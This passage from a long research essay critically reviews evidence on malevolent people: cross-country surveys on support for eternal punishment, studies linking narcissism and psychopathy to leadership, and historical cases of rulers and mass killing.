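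The second check offers only limited reassurance. If 20 percent of the people who passed the filters met the rule and the excluded people had clicked at random, putting them back should have cut the share to about 10 percent. The share hardly changed, so the excluded people were probably not answering at random. Some may have been attentive but failed a check by mistake. Others may have favored the most extreme answer to every question, and people with a milder form of that habit could have passed the filters. The rule about contradictions catches people who set both sliders to the top, but not people who agree strongly with the statement, choose the last option for duration and set the second slider low.

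Carelessness also seems to differ by country. One reader of the essay noticed that in a supplementary table, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58 percent of humanity deserves eternal pain. The researchers explained that the table included almost everyone, attentive or not, and that after filtering, the figure fell to 10 percent. The reader replied that if the filters had removed so much noise from the Chinese data, more noise probably remained there than in the American and British data. The reader also suggested using response times to model how likely each person was to be careless. The researchers had not timed individual questions, and thought that modelling carelessness without those times would require assumptions they did not accept.

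Many respondents contradicted themselves even after filtering. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell to punish evil people forever, but only 25 percent agreed and also chose "Forever" as the right duration. This is a real contradiction, since the statement itself contains the word "forever." Only 10.5 percent gave both answers and also said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such punishment. This further drop need not reflect a contradiction, because someone could consistently want an eternal hell for a few thousand people. The researchers exclude such respondents because they want to identify people who would condemn many.

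Comparisons between countries are the weakest part of the survey. The researchers recruited the British participants and many of the American ones through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and those in the other four countries through a similar service called Positly. Differences between the two services could look like differences between nations. Among the Americans, 39 percent of those on Prolific were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent of those on Positly, which is much closer to the figure in representative surveys. Professional translators prepared the questions, but even a well-translated word can have different associations in different countries. In Buddhism, for example, the nearest equivalent of hell is a place that people leave once they have exhausted their bad karma.

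### Whether people mean it

Even attentive respondents may agree with the statement without wanting what it describes. The researchers suggest that people hurrying to maximize their hourly earnings might read the question as asking whether they disapprove of evil people, and answer that they strongly do. Others may like the idea of hell as a deterrent, wanting people to fear eternal pain but not wanting anyone to feel it.

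Opinions about extreme suffering are also unstable. In *Survey Results* (2016), a blogger asked readers several abstract questions, including how sure of going to heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to one where death is the end. Their answers were inconsistent, though the blogger had expected a person who chose oblivion over suffering in one case to do so in others. Blog readers are an unusual sample, but they had more reason to think about the questions than people paid for each survey they complete.

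In reply, the researchers argue that the gap between stating a wish and acting on it may shrink. With a powerful enough AI, acting on a wish could be as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because the AI would ask what the user wanted and then do it. They see this as continuing an old trend. The crew of the Enola Gay probably could not have killed the people of Hiroshima by hand, but they were able to drop the bomb.

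This is a good reason not to dismiss the answers altogether, but a well-designed AI would not create a hell after a single click. It would ask the user to confirm, describe what the victims would go through and suggest alternatives, and nobody knows how many of these respondents would persist. If nine out of ten backed down, the remaining respondents would represent roughly 1 to 2 percent of adults, which is still tens of millions of people worldwide, though few of them would ever control such a system.

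### Polls on hell, torture and execution

Larger national polls show that belief in hell is common. In Lifeway Research's *Ligonier State of Theology 2025 White Paper* (2025), 57 percent of Americans agreed that hell is a real place where some people will be punished forever, compared with 54 percent in 2018. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, which questioned 6,485 adults according to Christianity Today (2021), 62 percent believed in hell. Evangelical Focus' *Almost half of young Germans say they believe in the existence of hell* (2026) describes a poll of more than 2,000 Germans in which 47 percent of those aged 18 to 29 believed in the biblical hell, compared with 20 percent of those aged 70 and over.

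Believing in hell is very different from wanting humans to create one, since most believers leave that punishment to God. People also seem readier to believe in heaven than in hell. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, described by Christianity Today, a majority believed in heaven in 13 of the countries, and in hell in only nine of those 13.

Views about who deserves hell are closer to what the six-country survey measured. Lifeway (2025) reports that 23 percent of Americans agreed that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation, while 71 percent disagreed, most of them strongly. Earls (2021) described a steady rise in agreement from 18 percent in 2014 to 26 percent in 2020, but the rise does not seem to have continued.

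Because of this doctrine, answers to the slider question can be a poor guide to what people want. A Christian who thinks that everyone sins and that any sin deserves damnation would have to answer that all of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, but may still hope that God forgives everyone. The question about duration is a better guide because it asks what should happen to the worst people rather than what they deserve.

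*Hell to Pay*, a 2016 study of a national sample of Americans, found that people who believed in the power of Satan and hell were considerably more punitive, both in general and about the death penalty, while people who often prayed, attended services and read scripture were less punitive. Fundamentalism and a literal reading of scripture no longer predicted punitiveness once the study took belief in evil into account. *Eternal outgroups* (Reece, Van Tongeren and Van Cappellen, 2023) found that beliefs about the afterlife also predict prejudice against people with different ideologies. Neither finding shows that the belief comes first, since punitive people may find hell easier to believe in. Religion also cannot fully explain support for eternal punishment, which was high in China, where most people are atheist or agnostic.

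Support for torture or the death penalty is weak evidence of support for eternal suffering. Pollsters usually ask about torture as a way to get information from suspected terrorists, and a person can approve of that in the hope of saving lives. An execution ends the prisoner's suffering, and many supporters of the death penalty see it as a deterrent or as protection for the public.

Polls on executing people for their beliefs are more relevant, because they show support for punishing more than ordinary crime. The fanaticism essay uses a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries to estimate that about 350 million Muslims, a little over a sixth of the world's total, support the death penalty for leaving Islam. The essay treats this as a minimum because Pew did not survey Saudi Arabia or Iran. However, the survey is now 13 years old, and people can endorse a penalty in religious law without wanting to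 see a neighbor executed. The survey is evidence of how many people might accept a very wide definition of the guilty, but not of how many would want the guilty to suffer forever.

### A stronger survey

A better study would start by recruiting random samples of each population in the same way everywhere. This is feasible on a large scale. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) covers religious and spiritual beliefs in 36 countries on six continents, and a similar project could include a few questions about punishment.

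The questions need just as much work. Half of the respondents should see "Forever" as the first option rather than the last, and everyone should also rate an opposite statement, such as "Nobody should suffer forever, whatever they have done." If people agree with both statements, their answers are not a reason for concern. The slider should allow answers far below 1 percent, so that respondents thinking of a few dictators don't have to choose between nobody and 80 million people.

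Researchers could separate support for deserved punishment from support for deterrence by asking people about a hell that no living person would ever know about. Such a hell could not deter anyone, so people who still wanted it would want the suffering itself. Crockett and colleagues used the same idea when they let people pay for punishment that the offender would never notice.

Researchers could also test how firmly people support extreme or eternal punishment. They could describe a particular wrongdoer, ask whether the punishment should stop after a year, a century or a million years, and repeat the questions a month later. A reader of the six-country survey proposed having an AI chatbot interview the people who gave the most extreme answers and gently argue for less suffering, to see how many would change their minds.

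## Studies of who seeks, gains and keeps power

Cruel people could end up in charge because dark traits make people want power more, help them get it, or help them keep it. Power might also make people worse. A survey that finds leaders nastier than average fits all of these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Screening candidates could keep out people who are already cruel, but not those whom power later corrupts.

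### Wanting power

People with dark traits tend to say they want power. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, correlated with motivation to gain power. It also cites O'Reilly and Pfeffer, who found that narcissists were more willing to engage in office politics and considered themselves more skilled at it.

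This link is partly a matter of definition, because Machiavellianism includes a drive for power, so questionnaires that measure it also measure ambition. The evidence is weaker for sadism, the trait that matters most for suffering risks. Early studies connected sadism with a desire for dominance and status, but sadists also tend to score high on the other dark traits, which could explain the connection. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) noted in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* that nobody had yet studied everyday sadism in politicians.

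### Getting ahead at work

Narcissists are slightly more likely to become leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, or 0.16 after correcting for measurement error. In most of these studies, students discussed a problem in a group with no appointed leader, and raters then judged who had led. Only six samples were of working adults, and their corrected correlation was 0.12.

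The advantage seems to fade as people get to know each other. The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, although this difference could be due to chance. In a 1998 study by Paulhus that Grijalva and colleagues describe, members of discussion groups found narcissists confident and entertaining at first, but hostile and cold after several weeks of meetings.

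Grijalva and colleagues think narcissists emerge as leaders because they are outgoing. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with emerging as a leader at 0.33. The product of the two, 0.18, slightly exceeds the 0.16 correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader, so narcissists would have no advantage over equally outgoing people. However, in two of the three studies in *Leader emergence*, the part of narcissism that concerns power predicted who would lead even after adjustment for the Big Five traits, which include extraversion. This matters because groups that defer to whoever most wants to be in charge will pick narcissists more reliably than groups that simply pick their most talkative members, some of whom happen to be narcissists.

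The link between psychopathy and leadership is also weak. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were clearly worse at transformational leadership, inspiring followers to work toward a shared goal. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely than other men to become leaders and were rated slightly better in the role. Women with these tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders but were rated worse.

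Psychologists usually divide workplace psychopathy into boldness, impulsiveness and meanness (Iowa State University, 2018). In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms suggest that boldness makes psychopathic people attractive as leaders. If so, organizations may be promoting bold people, only some of whom are mean, and the overall correlation exaggerates how much meanness helps. But impulsiveness probably holds people back, so the correlation could also understate how well someone callous and self-controlled would do, and this is the kind of person who worries Althaus and Baumann most.

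The best-known study of psychopaths in business is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, assessed 203 people whom the companies had chosen for management training. Some managed nobody, and 21 were chief executives or presidents of companies or divisions. Babiak scored each person on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, using interviews, personnel files and conversations with colleagues. Eight people, or 3.9 percent, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy of 30 points, while four-fifths scored 3 points or less.

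To compare these people with the general public, the researchers converted the scores to the scale of a shorter checklist. On that scale, 3 percent of the corporate sample reached the equivalent of the threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of a community sample. The corporate sample's average score was slightly lower, so its higher rate came entirely from a few extreme scorers. Only eight people were over the threshold, so the true rate among such trainees could be from about 2 to 8 percent. No second rater checked Babiak's assessments independently, although he reviewed some of them with Robert Hare, who developed the checklist.

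Psychopathy scores in these companies had almost no correlation with rank (0.02) and no relation to whether a company considered someone a future leader. The Psychologist gives the opposite impression by stating that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Some high scorers did hold senior jobs, including two vice presidents among the nine people who scored 25 or more. High scorers impressed colleagues as good communicators but received poor ratings as team players and managers. Their companies had still picked them for training, which suggests that charm can partly make up for bad work.

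### Claims about psychopathic chief executives

Journalists have repeatedly turned findings like these into claims about chief executives or bankers. An opinion piece in The New York Times stated that 10 percent of Wall Street employees were clinical psychopaths. Truthdig repeated the claim, then withdrew it in a correction, *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*. Hare, the supposed source of the figure, said it did not come from him or his colleagues. He added that the 4 percent figure from his study with Babiak applied only to that study's sample, which was not representative of managers, chief executives or the financial industry.

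Another popular claim, that one in five executives is a psychopath, comes from research by Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student, which the Australian Psychological Society publicized in 2016. In The New Daily's *The office psychopath is more common than we thought* (2016), Brooks gave a range of 3 to 21 percent from studies of about 1,000 people. The 21 percent figure came from 261 supply-chain professionals, so it is poor evidence about chief executives.

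A journal later retracted a review paper by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, that contained the one-in-five claim. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had accidentally paraphrased another student's dissertation, and that Brooks had done nothing wrong. The retraction therefore does not show that the figure was wrong.

Marcus Credé, who worked with Landay and Harms on their review, told Iowa State University that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths." The 12.9 percent estimate for organizations is not good evidence against this, because it rests largely on Babiak's sample and the supply-chain sample.

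### How a weak effect can add up

Even a weak correlation between narcissism and seeming like a leader can noticeably change who leads. Suppose that 5 percent of a group are highly narcissistic, and that an organization promotes the tenth of the group who seem most like leaders. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.16, as in Grijalva's pooled samples, a highly narcissistic person has a 16.8 percent chance of promotion and anyone else has a 9.6 percent chance. Highly narcissistic people then make up 8.4 percent of those promoted, compared with 5 percent of the whole group, even though the correlation accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in who seems like a leader.

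If narcissists have the same advantage at every promotion, their share keeps growing.

| Stage | Narcissists | Others | Share of narcissists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| After one promotion | 839 | 9,161 | 8% |
| After two promotions | 141 | 883 | 14% |
| After three promotions | 24 | 85 | 22% |

This calculation treats each promotion as a fresh judgment by people who are as easily impressed as those who decided the previous one. If every promotion rewarded the same first impression, the later rounds would add less, and the final share would be about 13 percent. If the correlation fell to 0.09 after the first promotion because colleagues knew the candidates better, the final share would be about 15 percent. Organizations that promoted people for good teamwork might reverse the trend.

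Babiak's data allow a rough test of whether promotions also favor psychopathic people. If promotions repeatedly favored them, vice presidents should have scored higher on psychopathy than supervisors, but they did not. The sample is too small to rule out a weak effect, but the data show no sign of a strong one. Most of the evidence on narcissism comes from students in short exercises, so it is uncertain whether real promotions favor narcissists to this extent.

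### Dark traits in politicians

Maier and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 1,632 candidates in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022. The candidates rated six statements designed to measure the dark factor (D), such as "I want my rivals to fail," and on average reported moderate levels of dark traits. Younger, more right-leaning and more ideologically extreme candidates scored higher. According to *What is malevolence?*, the candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points above German students on the five-point scale.

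The gap is large, especially since dark traits usually decline with age and the candidates were 45 on average. But the questionnaire may have caused some of it. The researchers needed statements mild enough for politicians to answer, and people agree more readily with mild statements than with harsh ones. Some statements also nearly describe the job. A candidate almost has to want rivals to fail, and a politician who believes in hiding things to protect a reputation may only be cautious.

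The survey is also better evidence about people who seek power than about people who have it, because more than a third of the respondents were running for small parties without seats in parliament, and sitting members were less likely to answer.

Heads of government rarely fill in such questionnaires, so researchers usually ask experts to rate them. Of 40 studies of politicians' dark traits published between 2002 and 2025, about 80 percent relied wholly or partly on ratings by other people. *What is malevolence?* notes that psychologists tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population.

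The largest international comparisons come from Alessandro Nai, a political communication researcher in Amsterdam, and several colleagues. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 157 leaders who had run in 81 elections, using ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. It classed 14 of the leaders as having autocratic tendencies, and the scholars rated these 14 as less agreeable, less emotionally stable and higher in all three dark triad traits than the rest. *The personality of populists* (Nai and Martínez i Coma, 2019) found a similar pattern when it compared 33 populist candidates with 119 others.

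Both findings risk being circular. A scholar may give a leader a high psychopathy score because the leader has jailed journalists, and the score then appears to confirm that psychopathic people become autocrats. Scholars who dislike a leader's politics may also judge his character more harshly. Combining many ratings reduces individual errors, but it does not remove a bias that most raters share.

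Experts' ratings of the same politician can differ a lot. When seven Belgian political experts assessed a recent American president, they agreed little on most of the Big Five traits. Most experts have never met the politicians they rate, so they are mainly rating public behavior. Their ratings can still help predict what a leader will do in public, but they reveal little about whether he privately enjoys cruelty. Experts also do not rate ordinary people in the same way, so it is hard to say whether politicians as a group have unusually dark personalities.

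The pattern may apply only to men. ASCoR (2020), the research school where Nai works, reports that prominent female leaders scored somewhat lower on the dark triad. Nai is unsure whether this reflects a personality difference between men and women or the small number of women in power. Landay's review suggests another possibility, that people penalize women for conduct they tolerate in men, so fewer women with dark traits become leaders.

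### What voters reward

Candidates with dark personality traits sometimes do well in elections. Nai compared expert ratings of 122 candidates with their results in 55 national elections. Candidates rated more psychopathic tended to do better, but so did those rated more conscientious and more open to new experience. Extraverted candidates did worse, which is the reverse of what happens in student discussion groups.

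These results do not show that voters want cruel leaders. Someone may vote for a candidate who seems fearless, or for a party, and tolerate the candidate's callousness. Experts may also remember a candidate as bolder because they know the candidate won. An aggressive candidate can gain votes overall by exciting one group while repelling another, and election totals do not show these differences between voters. Researchers could study voters' preferences more directly by showing people descriptions of candidates who differ only in one dark trait, then asking them about their own personalities and fears.

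Dark traits probably help people gain power more in some conditions than in others. *What is malevolence?* cites work by Nai and Maier suggesting that narcissism is most useful to politicians in turbulent or highly competitive times, and Colgan's argument that revolutions favor people who are ambitious, ruthless and willing to take risks. In a stable democracy, most people with these qualities have to win over a party and then an electorate, whereas in a revolution or a coup, others may be afraid to oppose them. *What is malevolence?* also suggests that some systems, such as North Korea's, may select for malevolence so strongly that its rate in the population hardly matters. We can therefore learn little about how dictators rise from studies of managers and German candidates.

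### Keeping power

Dark traits may be less useful for keeping power than for getting it, at least where a leader has to answer to others. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a review by Roth and Klehe that pooled 166 samples. The review found that people with psychopathic traits did worse at their tasks, helped colleagues less and caused more trouble at work. Grijalva and colleagues summarize older research on failed managers, which found that bullying, arrogance and betraying trust were common reasons careers collapsed.

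Bad leaders can stay in power if nobody reports them. Iowa State University notes that people with abusive bosses often find another job rather than complain. Grijalva and colleagues describe a study of heads of Major League Baseball organizations in which the more narcissistic ones had higher turnover among their managers. A narcissistic leader may therefore have fewer critics over time, since those who object most are likely to leave.

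*What is malevolence?* acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether malevolent people hold on to power longer. It cites studies linking dark traits to success in business and politics, and notes that grandiose narcissists tend to be happier than others, which might help them endure the strain of leadership. Both pieces of evidence are indirect, and people whose careers show that they can gain power quickly may still lose it early.

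Evidence from companies is especially hard to apply to dictators. A board can dismiss a chief executive whom the staff despise, whereas a dictator's subordinates may have to kill or overthrow him. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would not face that danger, so the traits that end careers in business would do him much less harm.

### Whether power corrupts

If power makes people darker, leaders in office should have darker traits than those trying to win it. Maier and colleagues report that Nai and Martínez i Coma found higher scores on all three dark triad traits among populists in office than among populist challengers. But voters may have picked the darker candidates, and experts have had more chances to see incumbents behave badly.

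Evidence from workplaces is just as hard to interpret. *What is malevolence?* mentions a study that followed 1,526 people over time and found a weak link between supervising others and narcissism. The participants rated themselves, so promotion might have made them more willing to admit to a high opinion of their own abilities. In Babiak's sample, psychopathy scores did not rise with rank, which is evidence that companies did not strongly favor psychopathic people and that seniority did not make people much more psychopathic.

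Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that dark traits are relatively stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. But few people in personality studies ever gain much power, so these findings cannot rule out large personality changes in someone who has ruled a country for twenty years surrounded by flatterers.

Power can also change what people do without changing their personalities. A leader who no longer faces the restraints that mattered in the laboratory games, such as being seen or having to pay, may act more cruelly because he can now do what he always wanted. His scores on a personality test might stay the same even though he treats people much worse.

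To separate selection from corruption, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they gained power and compare them with similar people who did not. In *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)*, Maier, Oschatz and colleagues questioned candidates in Berlin in 2021 and again in 2023 to check the reliability of this six-statement questionnaire. A larger study of this kind could compare candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups should have similar personalities at the start, so if only the winners' scores later rose, holding office would be the likely cause.

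## Historical evidence on rulers, ideologies and mass killing

The idea that one ruler's character can lead to millions of deaths comes mainly from the cases of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Althaus and Baumann write that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered relatives to watch, that Mao took pleasure in watching torture, and that Hitler loved the film of his would-be assassins' executions.

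Death tolls are weak evidence of motive, since a ruler may kill a million people out of fear, conviction or indifference. Evidence of motive has to come from the stories of private cruelty, so it matters how reliable they are.

### Three stories of private cruelty

The story about Hitler reached Althaus and Baumann through John Toland's 1976 biography, which quotes Albert Speer. Speer is more cautious in his own memoir, where he recalls seeing photographs of the hanged men on Hitler's map table and hearing about a screening of the film that evening. He avoided the screening, so he did not see Hitler watch the film on that occasion, and one of Hitler's adjutants later remembered Hitler having little interest in the pictures. Speer also had a reason to portray Hitler as a monster, since he spent his later life presenting himself as a decent man whom Hitler had misled. There is good evidence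 that the hangings took place and were filmed, but not that Hitler enjoyed them.

The evidence about Stalin is stronger because it includes his own papers. In January 1939 he sent regional officials a telegram confirming that the party leadership had allowed "physical pressure" on prisoners since 1937. He also signed hundreds of lists of people whom the secret police proposed to punish, mostly by shooting. These documents prove that he authorized torture and murder, but they don't show that he enjoyed either. The detail about relatives comes from a 2002 article on tyrants by Betty Glad and is weaker evidence than the documents.

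The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Many historians of China have criticized the book for reading its sources one-sidedly and for relying on interviews that other scholars cannot check. Mao did defend terror as a policy, writing in a 1927 report on the peasant movement in Hunan that every rural area needed a period of it, but this does not show that he took pleasure in the results.

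All three men were plainly malevolent in the broad sense, but it is much less certain that they were sadists.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was predictable and to reinterpret earlier events to fit it. For example, a schoolboy's cruelty to a classmate would usually be forgotten, but biographers treat it as significant if he later becomes a dictator.

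This bias can make character and atrocity seem linked when they are not. Suppose ten rulers carried out mass killings and ten did not, and four in each group were cruel in private. If biographers uncover three of the four cases among the killers but only one among the others, private cruelty will look three times as common among the killers.

The same problem affects judgments of good character. Althaus and Baumann list several autocrats who governed comparatively well and seemed more benevolent, including Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. However, Turkish forces killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in 1937 and 1938, while Atatürk was president, and a biographer who began with those killings might judge his character very differently.

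Evidence from before the killing avoids this bias. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note that called Stalin "too rude" and proposed replacing him as the party's general secretary. The note showed foresight, but rudeness is very different from sadism. Early writings tend to reveal more about belief than about temperament. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that *Mein Kampf* set out Hitler's racial certainties and advocated violence almost a decade before he took power, and that Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. This evidence still needs a comparison group, because many revolutionaries have written such things and never taken power.

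### Leaders who died in office

The chance death of a ruler can come close to an experiment on how much individual rulers matter. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. When a leader falls in a coup or loses an election, the country's troubles may explain both the change of leader and what follows. A heart attack or plane crash is unlikely to be related to the economy, so Jones and Olken treated the timing of such deaths as chance. They excluded assassinations, which often have political causes. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, 57 died naturally or by accident in countries with enough economic data from around that time.

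For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. The two averages would differ somewhat even if leaders had no influence, because growth is erratic. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, chance alone gives the difference a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders matter, and successive leaders are no more alike than any two others, the variance rises to 2σ²/5 + 2θ², where θ is the change in yearly growth from having a leader one standard deviation better than average.

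The actual variance was 31 percent higher than chance would produce. With σ at 6 percentage points, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect. The study shows that replacing a leader changes growth, but not that it tends to improve it, since growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise.

The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect when democratic leaders died. They also repeated the test with the dates of death shifted five or six years earlier and found nothing unusual.

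A single country's history can't establish how much its leader mattered, even when economic growth changes sharply after his rule ends. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and 2.4 percent after his death. In China, it averaged 1.7 percent under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Researchers can be confident that leaders matter in general without being able to identify which ones did.

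A bigger limitation here is that the study is mainly about economic growth. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in foreign or civil wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the test could easily have missed a change. They also did not measure the leaders' personalities. Their results make it more plausible that an autocrat's character affects how many people he kills, but they did not test this directly.

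### Inbred kings

Hereditary monarchy also left a ruler's ability to chance, because a king's eldest son inherited the throne however capable he was. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) used this to study 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. Royal families had intermarried for centuries without knowing that inbreeding harms children, so Ottinger and Voigtländer treated a monarch's degree of inbreeding as close to random and used it to isolate the effect of mental ability.

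Carlos II of Spain, whose coefficient of inbreeding was 25.4 percent, is one example. The coefficient is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 12.5 percent for the child of an uncle and niece, as Carlos was, and 25 percent for the child of a brother and sister. His was higher because his parents' ancestors had also married their relatives. He did not talk until he was four, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, whose coefficient was 3.9 percent, was one of the most successful rulers of his time.

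The ratings of ability came from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded both monarchs and their states early in the twentieth century, so his opinion of a king could have influenced his opinion of the kingdom. However, Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, which should have biased his grades against the result. Ottinger and Voigtländer also used two outcomes that Woods did not grade, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability enlarged the state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent. Where parliaments or other bodies limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

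The study concerns intelligence rather than cruelty, and it counts conquest as success, so a king who seized his neighbor's cities and slaughtered their defenders would score well. Able rulers entered fewer international wars but won more of their battles. This is worrying because the same ability would also help a malevolent ruler.

Ottinger and Voigtländer also mention a study by Dube and Harish that used the sex of monarchs' first-born children as a source of random variation. It found that conflict was more common under queens than under kings. This seems to weigh against Althaus and Baumann's suggestion to elect more women because dark traits are more common in men. However, the result may be due more to how neighboring kings treated queens than to the queens themselves.

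### Presidents and war

Research on American presidents examines traits closer to the relevant ones, but it lacks random variation. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen, which found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. This is only indirect evidence about narcissism, which might lead a president to start a war for glory or to avoid one for fear of defeat.

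Voters may also choose a tougher candidate when they expect a war, in which case the danger explains both why they elected that president and why the country fought. Hindsight can affect the scores, as it can with other expert ratings of leaders. With fewer than fifty American presidents, one or two unusual cases can change the result.

### Counting the dead

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten largest account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 percent. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of these ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War, which it attributes mainly to rivalry between great powers, and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which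 it attributes mainly to greed.

The essay attributes 69 percent of deaths to fanatical actors and 60 percent to totalitarian regimes. These percentages cover only events that killed more than 500,000 people each, which account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths. The choice of which famines to include matters more than this cutoff. The essay includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million, on the grounds that neither government intended the deaths.

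| Deaths counted | Total | Fanatical actors | Totalitarian regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with more than 500,000 deaths, as in the essay | 253 million | 69% | 60% |
| All 116 events, with none of the added deaths in either category | 266 million | 65% | 58% |
| The essay's total plus the famines of British India | 280.5 million | 62% | 55% |
| The essay's total plus the Great Leap Forward | 283 million | 72% | 65% |
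| The essay's total plus both | 310.5 million | 66% | 59% |

The last three rows use 27.5 million for British India and count the Great Leap Forward as both fanatical and totalitarian. Fanatical actors account for a majority in every row, so the general finding does not depend on these choices.

The finding depends on who counts as a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors classified the events, and they acknowledge that they are not historians and made debatable judgments. Their definition also makes the finding partly circular, because one of its three criteria for fanaticism is readiness to use any means, which people who commit mass murder have usually shown. A stronger study would ask historians to rate movements from their early writings, without telling them how many people each movement later killed.

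The list also contains only atrocities. To estimate how dangerous fanatical governments are, researchers would need to include the ones that did not kill on this scale.

Deaths are an imperfect measure of suffering. The fanaticism essay notes that North Korea's government has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, so it barely registers in a count of deaths. But most of the country's 26 million people live in misery, and the prison camps use torture and forced labor. A future regime that kept its victims alive would be even harder to identify from death counts.

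### Personality, ideology or institutions

The atrocity data don't help much to separate ideology from institutions, because the two usually occurred together. The table below shows deaths in millions, derived from the essay's totals.

| | Totalitarian regimes | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 138 | 36 | 174 |
| Not classed as fanatical | 15 | 64 | 79 |
| Total | 153 | 100 | 253 |

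Only 15 million deaths, or about 6 percent, occurred under totalitarian regimes without a clearly fanatical motive. The essay argues that ideology comes before totalitarian rule, because Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views long before they took power, and people who think that much of humanity is irredeemably evil cannot give everyone equal rights. This argument is convincing about what such people want but less so about why they succeed, since Hitler's party was a fringe movement until the Depression and Lenin took power in a country that was losing a war.

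Korea is a useful test because one people ended up under two systems. The South is now more than 20 times richer than the North and far freer. Many economists treat this as evidence that institutions matter, though according to the essay, Kim Il-sung's ideology created the North's institutions. But the Soviet occupiers put Kim in power, so neither his beliefs nor his character can fully explain the difference. South Korea was also a dictatorship for decades, and in the summer of 1950 its forces shot tens of thousands of suspected communists.

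The best argument that a ruler's personality contributes to mass killing comes from comparing rulers with their successors. Althaus and Baumann observe that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but caused much less harm. If ideology and the one-party state were enough to produce mass murder, the killing should have continued after Stalin died in 1953. Similarly, the Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died in 1976 but gave up the campaigns that had killed millions. It still used lethal force, however. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

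Character alone explains the details less well. Khrushchev had approved arrests and executions on a large scale as party chief in Moscow and then Ukraine in the late 1930s. Lavrentiy Beria had run Stalin's secret police and proposed the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. Yet Beria also proposed the mass amnesty of March 1953 and banned torture during interrogations, probably to win support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. Neither man's character had suddenly changed. Both had served a ruler who demanded killing, and after his death they had more to gain from stopping it.

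Stalin himself therefore mattered a great deal, but the episode can't show which of his qualities mattered. Other things also changed when he died. His successors feared one another and wanted to make politics less deadly for themselves. When the party removed Khrushchev in 1964, it let him retire instead of executing him. Gorbachev inherited a state that had gone three decades without mass executions, so his restraint is weaker evidence about character than Khrushchev's.

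The successors' ideology also changed. They still believed in public ownership and one-party rule, but no longer thought that building communism required killing so many people. By the fanaticism essay's definition, they had become less fanatical, so its supporters can cite the decline in killing as evidence for their view. But because that definition includes violence, it will fit almost any such case.

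Personality and ideology are also hard to separate within one person. Althaus and Baumann cite surveys in which people with sadistic and psychopathic traits were more likely to support political violence. A cruel person may adopt an ideology because it permits cruelty, and may then make it harsher, as Stalin and Mao did with Marxism. But the surveys measure ordinary people's attitudes, and most people with such attitudes never lead a movement. Althaus and Baumann also argue that because psychopathy predicts murder, it probably contributes to mass murder too. The comparison is loose because a ruler, unlike a murderer, kills through officials and soldiers, many of whom take part out of obedience.

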